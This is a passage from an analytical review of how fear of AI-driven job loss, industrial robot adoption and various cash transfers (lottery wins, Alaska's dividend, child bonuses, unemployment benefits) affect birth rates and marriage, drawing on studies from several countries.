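Despite these fears, Hartley and colleagues found no statistically significant rise in job loss through late 2025 in occupations more exposed to AI, though their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate one. They cite earlier research showing that workers who expect to be laid off change how much they spend before it happens. Couples with the same fear could put off having a child, since a child would commit them to far more spending.

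Young people report more fear of losing work to AI than older people in some surveys but not in others. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades, compared with 71% of all adults. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in June 2026, reported by Konduparty for American Bazaar, found that 53% of Americans worried that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, with similar results across age groups. But Deutsche Bank found that 24% of workers under 35 were deeply concerned about losing their own job to AI, compared with 10% of those over 55. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) reports that about 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 believe that they or someone they know has already lost a job to AI.

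The Deutsche Bank figures appear in *AI anxiety is undermining families* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece in which the family-policy advocate Adrienne Schweer argues that young people are delaying children because of AI. She shows that young people worry about AI and that many people cite money as a reason for having fewer children, but she doesn't show that worry about AI leads people to have fewer children.

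No published survey appears to have asked people whether worry about AI has changed their plans for children. The nearest studies measure other reactions. For example, *The Impact of AI-Induced Job Replacement Anxiety on Work Motivation* (Yamada, Kursim and colleagues, 2026) examined Japanese workers' motivation, mental well-being and intention to leave their jobs. The UN survey of 73 countries asked about both AI and parenthood. Capital Ethiopia (2026) reports that AI came last among the worries it tested, while more than three-quarters of respondents were worried about economic insecurity and inequality. Some of that economic worry could be about AI. The ranking also covers many poorer countries, so it may not hold for office workers in rich ones.

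### How far fear alone could lower births

One way to estimate the effect of job insecurity is to scale down the effect of actually losing a job, such as the 5–9% drop in births among Austrian women whose employers closed. If a one-in-five chance of losing a job had a fifth of that effect, births would fall by 1–2%. In the United States, that would lower a TFR of 1.57 by 0.02 to 0.03, about the drop Comolli's estimates imply if unemployment rises by roughly two percentage points. The true effect could be larger, because a woman who fears losing her job may put off having a child until she knows whether she will lose it, while one who has already lost hers can start looking for another.

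Temporary workers provide a second benchmark. If the 53% of Americans who worry about AI in their household all reacted like European women on temporary contracts, births would fall by about 7%. That is almost certainly too high, because temporary workers also earn less and many of the 53% may be only mildly worried. If only the tenth of AI users who think they will probably lose their job reacted this way, births would fall by less than half a percent.

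A fall of a percent or two therefore seems more plausible than a collapse, as long as layoffs remain limited. A fall that small would be hard to detect, since the American rate fell by about 0.03 between 2024 and 2025 anyway.

However, the fear of losing work to AI might last longer than the fear of a recession. A worker on a temporary contract can hope for a permanent one in the same occupation, but AI also threatens careers that have not started yet. *When AI threatens future careers*, a study of university students, distinguishes fear for one's current job from fear for one's future occupation. If AI keeps improving, a student who waits to see which occupations survive could wait for many years, and by then some of the postponed births would no longer be possible. People might instead get used to the uncertainty and stop treating a secure career as something they need before having a child,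 as many migrants in Sweden and Norway seem to have done.

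## What industrial robots did to births and marriage

Industrial robots resemble AI more than any other shock that researchers have linked to birth rates, because they take over tasks that people used to do, and those tasks do not return to people when the economy recovers. Robots seem to have changed the total number of births very little in the United States and Europe. In the United States, they shifted births from married to unmarried women. In Sweden, men with less education became slightly less likely to have a first child, while male graduates became slightly more likely to.

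### How researchers measure robot exposure

The International Federation of Robotics, a trade association, collects figures on the industrial robots in each country and industry. It counts machines that work without a human operator and that a company can reprogram for different jobs, such as welding, painting or packing, but it does not count software.

Robot exposure is the growth in robots relative to the number of workers an industry had at the start. Matysiak, Andersson and Hardy (2026), in *Technological Change, Labour Markets and Family Behaviours in Sweden*, calculated it for each Swedish industry like this:

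exposure = (robots now − robots in 1993) ÷ workers in 1993 − output growth since 1993 × (robots in 1993 ÷ workers in 1993)

The part after the minus sign removes the robots an industry would have bought anyway to produce more goods in the same way as before. By 2017 the Swedish car industry had added 596 robots for every 10,000 people it employed in 1993. After the deduction for higher output, its exposure was 423, compared with 2 in textiles. Dividing by the 1993 workforce keeps layoffs from distorting the measure, since the number of robots per current worker would rise if a factory cut staff without buying any robots.

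Nobody counts robots by region, so regional studies estimate them from the local mix of industries. If 10% of a region's workers made cars before robots spread, and the national car industry has 50 robots per 1,000 workers, cars add 5 robots per 1,000 workers to that region's exposure. This assumes an industry's robots are spread evenly across its workers, so a plant with no robots counts the same as a fully automated one. The main American study and Costanzo's European one also don't subtract the growth in robots that comes from growth in an industry's output, so their measures partly reflect how fast industries grew.

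Researchers use robot adoption in other countries as an instrumental variable to keep local business booms from distorting the results. Matysiak and colleagues, for example, used robot adoption in Finnish industries to predict adoption in Swedish ones. In the American data, more exposure to robots was associated with incomes that were 1.7% lower before this correction and 4.2% lower after it.

The method cannot remove the effects of booms that reach both countries at once. If foreign demand for machinery surged, Finnish and Swedish manufacturers might both buy robots, and Swedish workers might have more children because their pay had gone up. Adjusting for output should remove some of this bias, but probably not all of it.

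### Fewer births within marriage in the United States

Anelli, Giuntella and Stella (2024), in *Robots, Marriageable Men, Family, and Fertility*, found that robots did not change the overall American fertility rate but lowered births within marriage and raised births outside it. They compared 741 local labour markets between 2005 and 2016, using robot adoption in nine European countries as the instrumental variable. The figures below come from their 2021 working paper and show the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure, or 1.9 more robots per 1,000 workers.

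| Outcome | Average | Effect of robots | Relative change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Births per 100 women aged 16–50 | 5.9 | 0.0 | None |
| Births to married women, per 100 women | 3.3 | −0.4 | −12% |
| Births to unmarried women, per 100 women | 1.9 | +0.3 | +15% |
| Share of people who are married | 41.2% | −0.4 points | −1% (not significant) |
| Share who are divorced | 9.8% | +0.9 points | +9% |
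| Share who live with an unmarried partner | 3.9% | +0.4 points | +10% |

These effects seem larger than those in the average American area. Nationally, robots rose from 1.3 to 2.4 per 1,000 workers over the period, a little under 60% of a standard deviation. That would imply about 7% fewer births within marriage and 9% more outside it. The finding that total births were unchanged is also uncertain, because the standard error allows for a rise or fall of roughly 7% for each standard deviation increase in robots.

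Births within marriage fell mainly among women over 30, while births outside marriage rose mainly among women under 30. The two changes therefore mostly involved different women, rather than the same couples having the same children without marrying. Women who were married also had fewer births, so the decline in births within marriage was not due only to fewer women being married.

Robots did not raise unemployment in these places. Men's incomes fell by 5.8% and women's by a statistically insignificant 1.6%, but the share of people in work rose by about three percentage points for both sexes. Anelli and colleagues think that robots destroyed well-paid factory jobs while higher productivity created lower-paid service jobs. The rise in employment may be why total births did not fall, whereas they had fallen in areas that lost work to Chinese imports. The American results are a limited guide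 to the effects of AI because they describe an economy in which displaced workers could find other jobs.

Anelli and colleagues also looked at women aged 45 and over, who have usually finished having children. With more robots, married women in this group had 3.7% fewer children and unmarried women had 21% more. This is weak evidence about completed fertility, because most of these women had their children before robots were common, and divorce alone could produce the pattern by moving mothers from the married group to the unmarried one.

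### Regional patterns in Europe

European regions show equally small effects on average. *Industrial Robots and Regional Fertility in European Countries* (Matysiak, Bellani and Bogusz, 2023) studied Czechia, France, Germany, Italy, Poland and the United Kingdom up to 2017. The total fertility rate changed significantly only in Italy, where one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered it by about 0.012, or roughly 1% of the country's current rate. The fall in Italy was among women under 30, especially those aged 25 to 29. In Germany, birth rates fell only among women in their late thirties and early forties, and France showed no significant effect at any age.

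The effects differed between regions. In Germany, which has more robots per worker than the other five countries, robots lowered births in regions with many factories and in regions where few people had higher education. Births sometimes rose in better-educated and more prosperous regions. The results for France, Czechia and Poland did not always follow this pattern. Matysiak, Bellani and Bogusz ran 175 regressions, so some of their statistically significant results are probably due to chance.

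In Germany, France and Italy, births fell more where women held a larger share of factory jobs. One suggested reason is that women moved out of manufacturing faster than men and often ended up in insecure service jobs. The American explanation, that robots mainly hurt men's prospects, therefore does not easily apply to these countries.

Costanzo looked at when women had their first child, using 59 regions in seven countries from 2000 to 2021. On average, robots had no clear effect on the age at first birth. But the effect depended on how educated the women in a region were. He called a region low-, mid- or high-skilled if its share of women with that level of education was above the European average, so one region could belong to two groups. For each extra robot per 1,000 workers, his main estimates are:

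| Type of region | Difference from other regions, in years | Total effect in these regions, in years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low-skilled | −0.32 | −0.28 |
| Mid-skilled | +0.23 | +0.04 |
| High-skilled | −0.23 | −0.18 |

Costanzo emphasises the first column and concludes that robots delayed births in mid-skilled regions. The second column adds the effect common to all regions in each estimate, which shrinks the delay to about two weeks. A more cautious reading is that women in low- and high-skilled regions had their first child two or three months earlier, while little changed in mid-skilled ones. In the low- and high-skilled regions, births rose among women in their early and mid-twenties and fell by roughly as much among women in their early thirties, so total fertility stayed about the same.

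The pattern makes sense if robots mainly replaced routine jobs, which people with a mid-level education often hold, and created work for people with the least and the most education. But regional data cannot show who changed their plans. If first births came earlier in a region with many low-skilled women, the mothers could still have been graduates.

### Swedish workers in the population registers

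Matysiak and colleagues used Swedish registers to link people's industries to the births of their children. They followed nearly everyone in the country aged 18 to 45 from 1994 to 2017, including more than three million women and three million men who were childless when they entered the study. For each year, they knew which industry a person worked in that November, and therefore how far robots had spread in that industry. They dated conceptions nine months before each birth and compared people in industries with more robots to those in industries with fewer.

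On average, the differences were tiny. A one-standard-deviation increase in robot exposure multiplied the chance of a first birth by 0.99 for employed women and 0.96 for employed men. The hazard ratios for second and third births, marriage and divorce were all between 0.97 and 1.03. Matysiak and colleagues do not say how many robots a standard deviation represents, so these numbers cannot be compared directly with the American ones.

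The researchers found larger differences when they separated people by education, and when they looked at people who had left a robotised industry and were not working.

| Group | First birth | First birth, instrumental variable (95% range) | Marriage | Divorce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employed women, basic education | 1.01 | 1.01 (0.92–1.11) | 1.02 | 1.05 |
| Employed women, middle | 0.97 | 0.95 (0.86–1.05) | 1.01 | 1.03 |
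| Employed women, tertiary | 1.03 | 1.05 (0.97–1.13) | 1.03 | 0.86 |
| Employed men, basic education | 0.94 | 0.91 (0.82–1.01) | 0.98 | 1.06 |
| Employed men, middle | 0.99 | 0.98 (0.89–1.08) | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Employed men, tertiary | 1.05 | 1.06 (0.95–1.18) | 1.03 | 0.88 |
| Women out of work | 0.90 | 0.88 (0.75–1.03) | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| Men out of work | 0.91 | 0.83 (0.72–0.96) | 0.94 | 1.05 |

(All figures are hazard ratios for one standard deviation more exposure. The ranges are approximate and follow from the paper's standard errors.)

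Men with basic education became 6% less likely to have a first child at any given time, and men with tertiary education became 5% more likely. Suppose 80% of men with basic education would otherwise become fathers by 45. The 6% reduction, a hazard ratio of 0.94, would lower that share to about 78% if it stayed constant. For men who were out of work the whole time, with a ratio of 0.83, the share would be about 74%.

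"Basic" education in this study includes people who finished upper secondary school, whom Costanzo counts as mid-skilled. His results and the Swedish ones therefore agree better than their labels suggest. In both, the groups whose first births came later or less often than others' included many people who had finished school but not gone to university.

The instrumental-variable estimates are too imprecise to settle whether robots caused these differences in first births. For all six groups of employed people, the range includes 1, the value for no effect. Among people out of work, only the 17% fall for men clearly differs from zero; the 12% fall for women does not. Matysiak and colleagues do not report statistical significance because they studied the whole population, which removes sampling error but not doubt about cause. Exposure differed between only fifteen groups of industries, so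 another change in car-making or pharmaceuticals could look like an effect of robots.

Even the result for men out of work should be interpreted cautiously, because it compares jobless men who last worked in a heavily robotised industry with those from a less robotised one. It does not show that robots caused their job loss, and it does not compare them with men who were still working.

### A widening gap by education

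The evidence that robots widened the gap between more and less educated people is strongest for divorce. In the instrumental-variable estimates, robot exposure raised the divorce rate by about 8% among men and women with basic education and lowered it by 17–18% among those with tertiary education, with small standard errors. For first births, the gap widened mainly among men. Swedish graduates already had first children at a higher rate than people their age with basic education, so robots added to an existing difference.

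Matysiak and colleagues attribute the gap to the different effects robots had on each group's work. They cite research from several countries showing that pay rose faster for graduates in industries that automated, because graduates were needed to program, maintain and supervise the machines, while less educated workers had stagnant pay and less secure jobs. Graduates with more money could more easily afford a child. The Swedish study did not test this explanation directly, because it did not trace how exposure to robots changed people's earnings before they had children.

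German data show a similar divide between types of job. *Structural labour market change, cognitive work, and entry to parenthood in Germany* (Bogusz, Matysiak and Kreyenfeld, 2025) combines a survey of what people do at work with family histories from 1984 to 2018. It finds that women and men in non-cognitive jobs became less and less likely to have a first child. Bogusz's doctoral dissertation, *Structural labor market changes, family behavior, and well-being in Europe* (2025), finds that people in highly cognitive jobs, which involve complex, non-routine tasks, were the least likely to remain childless. Mothers in these jobs were also the most likely to return to work after their first child, and women in cognitive jobs more often had a second.

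This is surprising, because Adda and colleagues found that career breaks cost German women more if they worked in analytical or interpersonal jobs. Secure work and higher incomes seem to have mattered more than that cost. However, the German study measured what tasks jobs involved, not whether machines had been introduced. Trade also reduced demand for routine work, and people who end up in cognitive jobs differ from others in many ways that could affect whether they have children.

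Jobs that machines cannot easily do may make it harder to start a family. Luo, Jarosz and Matysiak argue that the constant learning these jobs require takes time and energy that people could otherwise spend on having children. If AI made such learning a normal part of every job, it could delay births even among people who never lost work.

### China

Robots reduced employment more in China than in the United States. Giuntella, Lu and Wang (2024) found in *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?* that a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to robots lowered employment by 7% and hourly earnings by 8%. The gaps between men and women narrowed, as they did in the United States. Yu, Zhang and Yan (2024) found in *Robots, gender economic opportunities and household adjustment* that the gaps in income, working hours and labour force participation shrank more in regions that introduced robots.

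If lost jobs matter more for births than lower pay, births should have fallen more in China. The available evidence suggests they did, but it is poor. My First Paycheck's *China's Automation Boom Linked to Plummeting Birth Rates*, a short unsigned article, reports that exposure to robots reduced the number of children by 9.4% on average, with stronger effects among young adults and manufacturing workers. It does not name the study or specify the increase in robots behind that figure, so the figure can't be used for a forecast.

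### Why Swedish birth rates barely reacted

Matysiak and colleagues conclude that robots contributed negligibly to Sweden's falling birth rate. The effects were small and applied mainly to people in manufacturing, and a rise in births among graduates offset some of the fall among others. Displaced workers also tended to find new jobs, though often worse ones, so the group with the largest fall in births stayed small.

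As a rough calculation, suppose a fifth of young men worked in robotised industries and exposure to robots rose by one standard deviation for all of them. With a hazard ratio of 0.96, men's first births would fall by about 0.8%. Sweden's total fertility rate fell by about 14% between 2010 and just before the pandemic. Even if the true effect were several times larger, robots would explain only a small part of that decline.

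The study could still have missed some of the effect. If displaced factory workers competed for jobs in shops and warehouses, they might have lowered the pay of workers there, whom the study counts as unexposed. Regional studies should capture such indirect effects, and they also found little change in total births.

A second omission matters more for AI. The Swedish models adjust for whether a person has a job, so when someone loses work to a robot and then puts off having a child, they count most of the delay as an effect of not working rather than of robots. The effect of losing work could be large. Employed men in the study had first children at twice the rate of men without a job, and employed women at 1.76 times the rate of women without one. Part of that difference reflects illness and other things that keep people out of both work and parenthood, but part may be due to the lack of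 work itself. The omission changes little if robots kept few Swedes out of work for long, but if AI kept many people out of work, models like these would leave out most of the harm.

### What robots imply for generative AI

Matysiak and colleagues found only small effects from robots, but they expect generative AI to cause "further substantial postponement of family formation". They argue that AI will make robots cheaper and more capable, so that they spread beyond factories. They also cite early evidence that AI reduces the hiring of young graduates and others starting their careers, whose job prospects strongly influence when they have children.

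The first argument supports a small effect better than a substantial one. If robots spread to warehouses, kitchens and hospitals and had the same effect on workers there as on Swedish factory workers, more people would have hazard ratios close to 1. National birth rates might then fall slightly, or not at all if enough graduates gained.

The second argument is more convincing, though not because of the Swedish data. That study measures exposure through a person's current or last job, so a graduate whom nobody hires counts as having no exposure. Better support comes from Currie and Schwandt, who found a lasting loss of births among women who faced high unemployment in their early twenties. But that loss was only 0.7% for each percentage point of unemployment, so only a large and lasting fall in entry-level hiring would have a substantial effect.

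Generative AI could also reverse the pattern by education. Swedish graduates probably had more children because robots made their skills more valuable, not because a degree protects people from any new technology. If AI can do the analysis, programming and supervision that robots created demand for, graduates could delay having children or have fewer. The gap between graduates and others might then narrow, but only because graduates were having fewer children. The German pattern could reverse for the same reason, since highly cognitive jobs may have encouraged parenthood mainly because machines could not yet do them.

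How much births fell would depend above all on how many people ended up without work. If the share of young men with a job dropped from 80% to 75%, and men without one had first children at half the rate of the rest, as in the Swedish registers, men's first births would fall by about 3%. This estimate is probably too high, because not all of the difference between employed and jobless men is due to their jobs. But it is more than three times the 0.8% calculated for robots on the assumption that everyone kept working.

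## Whether cash raises births

If AI put many people out of work, governments might replace part of their lost wages with a basic income. Research on lottery winners suggests that unconditional cash raises births only slightly. Payments tied to having children raise births much more for the same money. Most of this evidence comes from people who had a job or could expect to find one.

### Lottery winners in Sweden

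Lotteries offer the cleanest test of the income effect, because chance decides who gets the money. In *Fortunate Families?* (2026), Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues studied about 77,000 Swedes aged 18 to 44 who took part in lotteries between 1986 and 2011. They compared only people who had the same chance of winning each prize. In one scratch-card game, winners drew a sum between 50,000 and 5 million kronor, so the researchers compared people who drew in the same year under the same rules.

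The table shows how many more children people had for each million kronor they won. A million kronor was about $140,000, or five to six years of disposable income for the median Swede.

| Years after the draw | Extra children per 100 men (95% range) | Extra children per 100 women (95% range) | Extra children per 100 people (95% range) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.1 (0.1 to 4.0) | 0.2 (−1.3 to 1.7) | 1.2 (−0.1 to 2.5) |
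| 5 | 4.3 (0.7 to 7.9) | 0.9 (−2.4 to 4.1) | 2.9 (0.5 to 5.4) |
| 10 | 5.6 (0.4 to 10.8) | 0.8 (−2.9 to 4.5) | 3.3 (0.1 to 6.6) |

Over ten years, a million kronor raised the number of children men had by 14% and the number women had by 2%. The estimate for women is not statistically significant, and the gap between men and women could also be due to chance (p = 0.14).

Cesarini and colleagues estimate that longer periods of marriage explain 20–40% of men's extra children. Winning a million kronor raised an unmarried man's chance of marrying within five years by 4.7 percentage points, from about 16%. Most of the rise seems to have come from men with below-median incomes. The gap between men and women in extra children was widest among winners over 35, probably because women of that age have less time left to conceive.

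It is unclear how much of this would carry over to a basic income. A lottery winner becomes richer than the other men looking for a partner. If women mainly care how a man's income ranks against other men's, paying everyone the same amount would leave the ranking unchanged and do little for marriage. If couples instead wait to marry until the man is financially secure enough, a basic income could help many men reach that point. The Swedish data can't separate these explanations.

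Some winners received monthly instalments of 10,000 to 50,000 kronor for 10 to 50 years. For the winner, this is much like a generous basic income. Cesarini and colleagues report little evidence that instalments affect people differently from lump sums, although only 266 of the prizes in the births study were paid in instalments. Winners also kept working and cut back only modestly, so the study mostly shows how extra money affects people who still earn a wage.

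### Lottery winners in the United States and Taiwan

American lottery winners had children sooner but did not have more of them. Bulman, Goodman and Isen (2025), in *The Effect of Financial Resources on Marriage and Fertility*, used tax records for more than 888,000 people aged 25 to 44 who won at least $1,000 in a state lottery between 2000 and 2019. They compared how the lives of people who won large and small prizes changed after the win. They then subtracted any difference that appeared at the same ages between people who would win large and small prizes later.

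Each $100,000 won raised the chance of having a child in the following year by 0.4 percentage points, and by 0.9 points among people who had no children. The prizes had no clear effect in later years. After five years, the winners had about as many children as they would have had without the money, and the data rule out an increase of more than one child per 100 people for each $100,000. Only prizes above $1 million seem to have increased the total number of children, and that result is only marginally significant.

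The money appears to have helped some parents stay at home. In the comparison group, four times as many people who had just had a child were working or studying as were doing neither. Among winners who had a child earlier because of the prize, nearly twice as many were doing neither as were working or studying. The timing of marriage also mattered, since more than half of the early births among single people without children came together with a marriage.

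Tsai, Han and colleagues (2025) found that winning NT$5 million (roughly $160,000) in the lottery in Taiwan led to six more children per 100 winners. Most of these were first children, and about 29% of the effect came from more people marrying. Winning raised births less among people who already had children, but they spent more on each child, such as by buying a home near better schools or paying for education abroad. This fits Becker's argument that richer parents mainly spend more per child.

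Cesarini and colleagues put the results for the three countries on the same scale, using an earlier version of the Taiwanese study.

| Country | Extra children per 100 people after five years, for each $100,000 | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sweden | 2.1 | 0.3 to 3.9 |
| Taiwan | 1.4 | 0.6 to 2.1 |
| United States | 0.1 | −0.9 to 1.0 |
| All three combined | 1.0 | 0.4 to 1.5 |

The three results differ slightly more than chance would easily explain (p is about 0.045), so the combined figure may not describe any one country well. Bulman and colleagues limited their sample to prizes similar in size to the Swedish ones and still found no difference between men and women. They conclude that legal and social differences between the countries are the likely reason the results differ, but they can't say which of those differences matter.

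Five years is also too short to tell whether people had more children or just had them earlier. The Swedish figures are more informative because the gap had not closed after ten years, though the range for that estimate almost reaches zero. The longest follow-up is of an 1832 lottery in which the state of Georgia gave away land. According to Cesarini and colleagues, Bleakley and Ferrie (2016) found that over the next 18 years, winners had 18 more children per 100 men than those who won nothing. The average plot was worth about five years of an unskilled labourer's pay, similar in relative size to a million kronor today. But children could work on a farm, so land may have made them more useful as well as more affordable.

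In the budget model, births rise in proportion to a household's full income. The income effect is much weaker in all three modern studies. In Taiwan, 10% more wealth raised births by about 1.5%.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid almost every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. The amount has varied from about $300 to more than $2,000, and was $1,702 in 2024. Singh et al. knew of only two American evaluations of how a broad, long-running unconditional payment affected births, and both were about Alaska.

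Cowan and Douds (2022) used year-to-year changes in the size of Alaska's dividend. According to their abstract, quoted by Gript, births rose one and two years after larger payments. Two average payments in a row, rather than two minimum payments, would raise the general fertility rate from 80.0 to 86.5 births per 1,000 women, or about 8%. First births rose most, and disadvantaged groups responded more strongly. Yonzan and colleagues compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before 1982, and found about 13% more births in the first years of the dividend.

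Many of these births would have happened later anyway. In *A Cohort-by-Age Approach to Fertility Policy Evaluation*, Luo and Zhou (2026) compared women in Alaska with women in the rest of the country from 1976 to 2025, by age and year of birth. They separated the differences linked to age, which show when women had children, from those linked to year of birth, which show how many children women had in total. The dividend raised births among women in their early twenties and lowered them among women in their thirties. Completed fertility rose by about 0.1 children per woman in the earlier generations, with the largest gains among women born in the late 1960s. The projected gain for women starting to have children now is close to zero.

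The method assumes that the dividend changed the timing of births in the same way for every generation. That can't be quite right, because a woman who was already 33 in 1982 could not have responded by having children at 22. Luo and Zhou tested for differences between generations and found none, but their two components explain only about half of the variation in the estimates. Because only one state received the money, it is also hard to rule out the effects of other changes in Alaska's economy or population.

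Even a gain of 0.1 children per woman, or ten per 100 women, is surprisingly large compared with the lottery results. A long-term resident has received a little over $50,000 in total, so a couple has received about $100,000. In the lottery studies, that much money led to about one extra child per 100 people.

One reason for the difference may be that children receive the dividend too, so each child increases a household's payment. A family of four got $6,808 in 2024. At that year's rate, a child would bring a household more than $30,000 by the age of 18. Alaska's parents therefore receive both a small basic income and a child benefit, and the child benefit may account for much of the rise in births. A basic income paid only to adults could have a much weaker effect.

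### Trials of guaranteed income

Randomised trials of guaranteed income have been too small to detect effects of the size found among lottery winners. In the best-known recent American trial, the non-profit OpenResearch gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. If 15% of the second group had a child during that time, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 2.7 percentage points between the groups in either direction. Based on the combined lottery estimate, $36,000 per person would lead to about 0.3 extra births per 100 people, so the margin of error would be about eight times the effect.

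Baby's First Years, a trial that gave 1,000 low-income American mothers either $333 or $20 a month, has even less power to detect such an effect. It also recruited women who had just given birth, so it can't show whether cash helps people start a family.

In the mid-1970s, a Canadian guaranteed-income experiment let every family in Dauphin, Manitoba, claim a payment if its income fell below a set level. *The Town with No Poverty* (Forget, 2011) compared health records from Dauphin with those of similar people elsewhere in the province and found no evidence that births rose. But the experiment lasted only a few years, so couples could not count on the payments for as long as it takes to raise a child.

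Finland's basic income trial looks more relevant to AI-driven job loss because its participants were unemployed. In 2017 and 2018, Finland paid 2,000 people €560 a month and let them keep the money if they found a job. The payment was about as much as the basic unemployment benefit they would otherwise have received, so it changed income very little for those who stayed unemployed. *How Changes in Cash Transfers Can Affect Childbearing Among Low-Income Women* explains that reforms of this kind can change people's incentives as well as their income.

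### Payments for having a child

Child-linked payments have a clearer effect on births than unconditional cash, as the budget model predicts. *COVID-19 emergency cash transfer and pregnancy in Brazil*, which reviews earlier research, finds that payments tied to the number of children usually raise births, while the evidence on unconditional cash is inconclusive. Hart and Galloway (2023), in *Universal Transfers, Tax Breaks and Fertility*, note that nearly 90% of children in Europe and Central Asia receive some kind of "unconditional" transfer. These transfers are called unconditional because parents don't have to do anything in return, such as sending the child to school, but only families with children receive them.

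From 1988 to 1997, Quebec paid families a bonus for having a child, which at its most generous was C$8,000 for a third or later child and much less for a first or second. In *Subsidizing the Stork*, Milligan (2005) compared Quebec with the rest of Canada and found that births rose by about 12% on average, and by about 25% among families who qualified for the full amount.

In *Financial Incentives and Fertility*, Cohen, Dehejia and Romanov (2013) followed more than 300,000 women in Israel between 1999 and 2005, while the government was changing its monthly child allowances. An earlier version of the paper estimated that the average allowance for one more child raised births by 7.8%. Household income had only a small effect on births, which agrees with the lottery studies.

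In July 2007 Spain began paying €2,500 for each birth, and in May 2010 the government announced that the payment would stop at the end of the year. *Cash Transfers and Fertility* (González and Trommlerová, 2023) found that births rose by 3% after the payment began and fell by 6% after it ended. Just before the deadline, births briefly rose by about 4% because fewer women had abortions. The cancellation may have had a larger effect than the introduction because Spain was in a deep slump, when a lump sum would have mattered more to many couples.

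In earlier work on the Spanish payment, González (2013) found that mothers who received it stayed out of work longer after the birth. American lottery winners who had children early were also unusually likely to stay at home. So some parents in both countries used the money to spend more time with a baby.

Payments may raise births more among people who already have children. The Brazilian review describes an Argentine programme that paid poor households a monthly sum for each child. Births rose in households with at least one child but not among childless couples. Among lottery winners and in Alaska, however, first births responded most. A first child may require a bigger home and a break from work, which a large prize can pay for at once, while a monthly allowance covers only part of the cost.

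### Earlier births or additional ones

A payment that only leads people to have children earlier raises the TFR for a few years, whereas postponement lowers it temporarily. Luo and Zhou count the Canadian, Israeli and Spanish research among the studies that credibly measure the short-run response but generally can't tell whether the births are additional or just earlier.

In Israel, allowances also affected births among women near the end of their childbearing years, who had little time left to postpone a birth, so some of the births must have been additional. In Spain, the rush before the deadline was at least partly a matter of timing, since some women may have continued a pregnancy in 2010 instead of having a child a year or two later.

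An early rise in births after a cash payment begins can be misleading. In April 2016 Poland began paying 500 złoty a month, then about €115, for every second and later child up to the age of 18, and for first children in poor families. Births rose from about 369,000 in 2015 to 402,000 in 2017, according to Statistics Poland. They then fell to 375,000 in 2019, the year the government extended the payment to all children, and to about 252,000 in 2024. We would expect this pattern if couples had children earlier rather than having more of them. But the fall doesn't prove that the policy failed. The number of women in their late twenties and early thirties was shrinking, and births might have fallen further without the money.

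Hungary spent heavily on tax breaks, housing grants and loans that the state writes off when couples have enough children. Its TFR rose from about 1.2 in 2011 to about 1.6 in 2021, then fell to about 1.4 in 2024. South Korea raised its payments to parents of babies in 2023 and 2024, and its TFR has risen since. But at the same time, couples who had put off marriage during the pandemic were getting married, which would have raised births even without the payments. Neither country has an obvious comparison group, since the main policies applied nationwide.

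### What an extra birth costs

Each extra birth costs a government far more than the payment itself, because most of the money goes to parents who would have had a child anyway. Suppose Spain would have had 100 births without its €2,500 payment. With a 3% increase it had 103, and it paid for all of them:

103 × €2,500 = €257,500

The payment caused only three of those births. Families also received it for the other 100, which would have happened anyway, so each additional birth cost about €86,000, or 34 times the payment.

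The cost per extra birth depends heavily on the estimated effect of the payment. If the 6% fall after the cancellation is a better guide, 100 births with the payment would have been 94 without it. Spain would then have spent €250,000 on 100 payments for six extra births, or about €42,000 each. If half of the extra births would have happened later anyway, the cost of each additional child would double, to about €83,000 using this estimate or €172,000 using the smaller one.

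Quebec reduced this problem by paying most for third and later children. Fewer families have a third child, so a smaller share of the money goes to births that would have happened anyway. Poland's programme at first made the problem worse by also paying for millions of children born before it began.

Unconditional cash costs much more per birth than child-linked payments. In the combined lottery estimate, $100,000 produces about 0.0095 extra children per person within five years, or about $10.5 million per extra child, with a 95% range of about $7 million to $26 million. That is roughly a hundred times the Spanish figures, whereas under the budget model child-linked payments would be only about three times as effective for the same money. The model overstated the effect of income, as the Taiwanese result shows. The comparison is rough because the studies cover different countries and the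 Spanish estimates measure only the short-run response, but the gap is so wide that more precise estimates are unlikely to reverse the ranking.

### Whether money undoes the effect of losing work

The closest test of whether cash can offset the effect of job loss on births comes from American unemployment insurance. In *The Cyclicality of Births and Babies’ Health, Revisited*, Dettling and Kearney (2023) used the birth certificates of all children born in the United States between 2000 and 2019 to estimate when each was conceived. They then examined whether the effect of local unemployment on conceptions varied with the share of a typical woman's pay that benefits replaced.

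On average, each extra percentage point of unemployment lowered births by about 2%. The table, calculated from their estimates, shows how much benefits changed this effect.

| Share of pay that benefits replace | Change in births for each extra point of unemployment |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | −6.0% |
| 25% | −4.1% |
| 50% | −2.2% |
| 78% | −0.1% |
| 100% | +1.6% (not clearly different from zero) |

Observed replacement rates ranged from 25% to 78%, so the first and last rows are extrapolations. But the effect had almost disappeared at 78%. Dettling and Kearney conclude that unemployment lowers births because people run short of money.

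Survey data on individuals show a similar pattern. Women unemployed in the previous year were about 10% less likely to have had a recent birth, and this gap also closed as benefits approached full pay. Women who had not been unemployed showed no clear response to the local unemployment rate, which is evidence against a large effect from fear of job loss alone. Dettling and Kearney also cite Lindo and colleagues (2022), who found that men and women had more children 18 to 24 months after becoming unemployed if the maximum benefit was higher.

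The size of these effects is uncertain. A 2% fall in births for each percentage-point rise in unemployment is more than twice what Currie and Schwandt or Comolli found. Replacement rates also vary between groups of women partly because their pay does, since benefits replace a larger share of a low wage than a high one. Low-paid women may respond to unemployment differently for reasons unrelated to benefits.

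Studies of plant closures in countries with generous benefits seem to contradict the American result. In Finland, family income fell by only about 4% after a woman was laid off, yet couples had three fewer children for every 100 women who lost their jobs. Income did not explain the fall in first births in Norway either.

The lottery estimates make it hard to explain the Finnish loss of births by lost income. Based on the ten-year Swedish result for men and women together, it would take a prize of about 900,000 kronor per woman to produce three extra children per 100 women. That is five years of disposable income for the median Swede, and more than five times what the Finnish families would have lost even if the 4% fall in income had lasted all eleven years of the study. The result for women alone implies a prize of nearly 4 million kronor, but that estimate is too imprecise to rely on.

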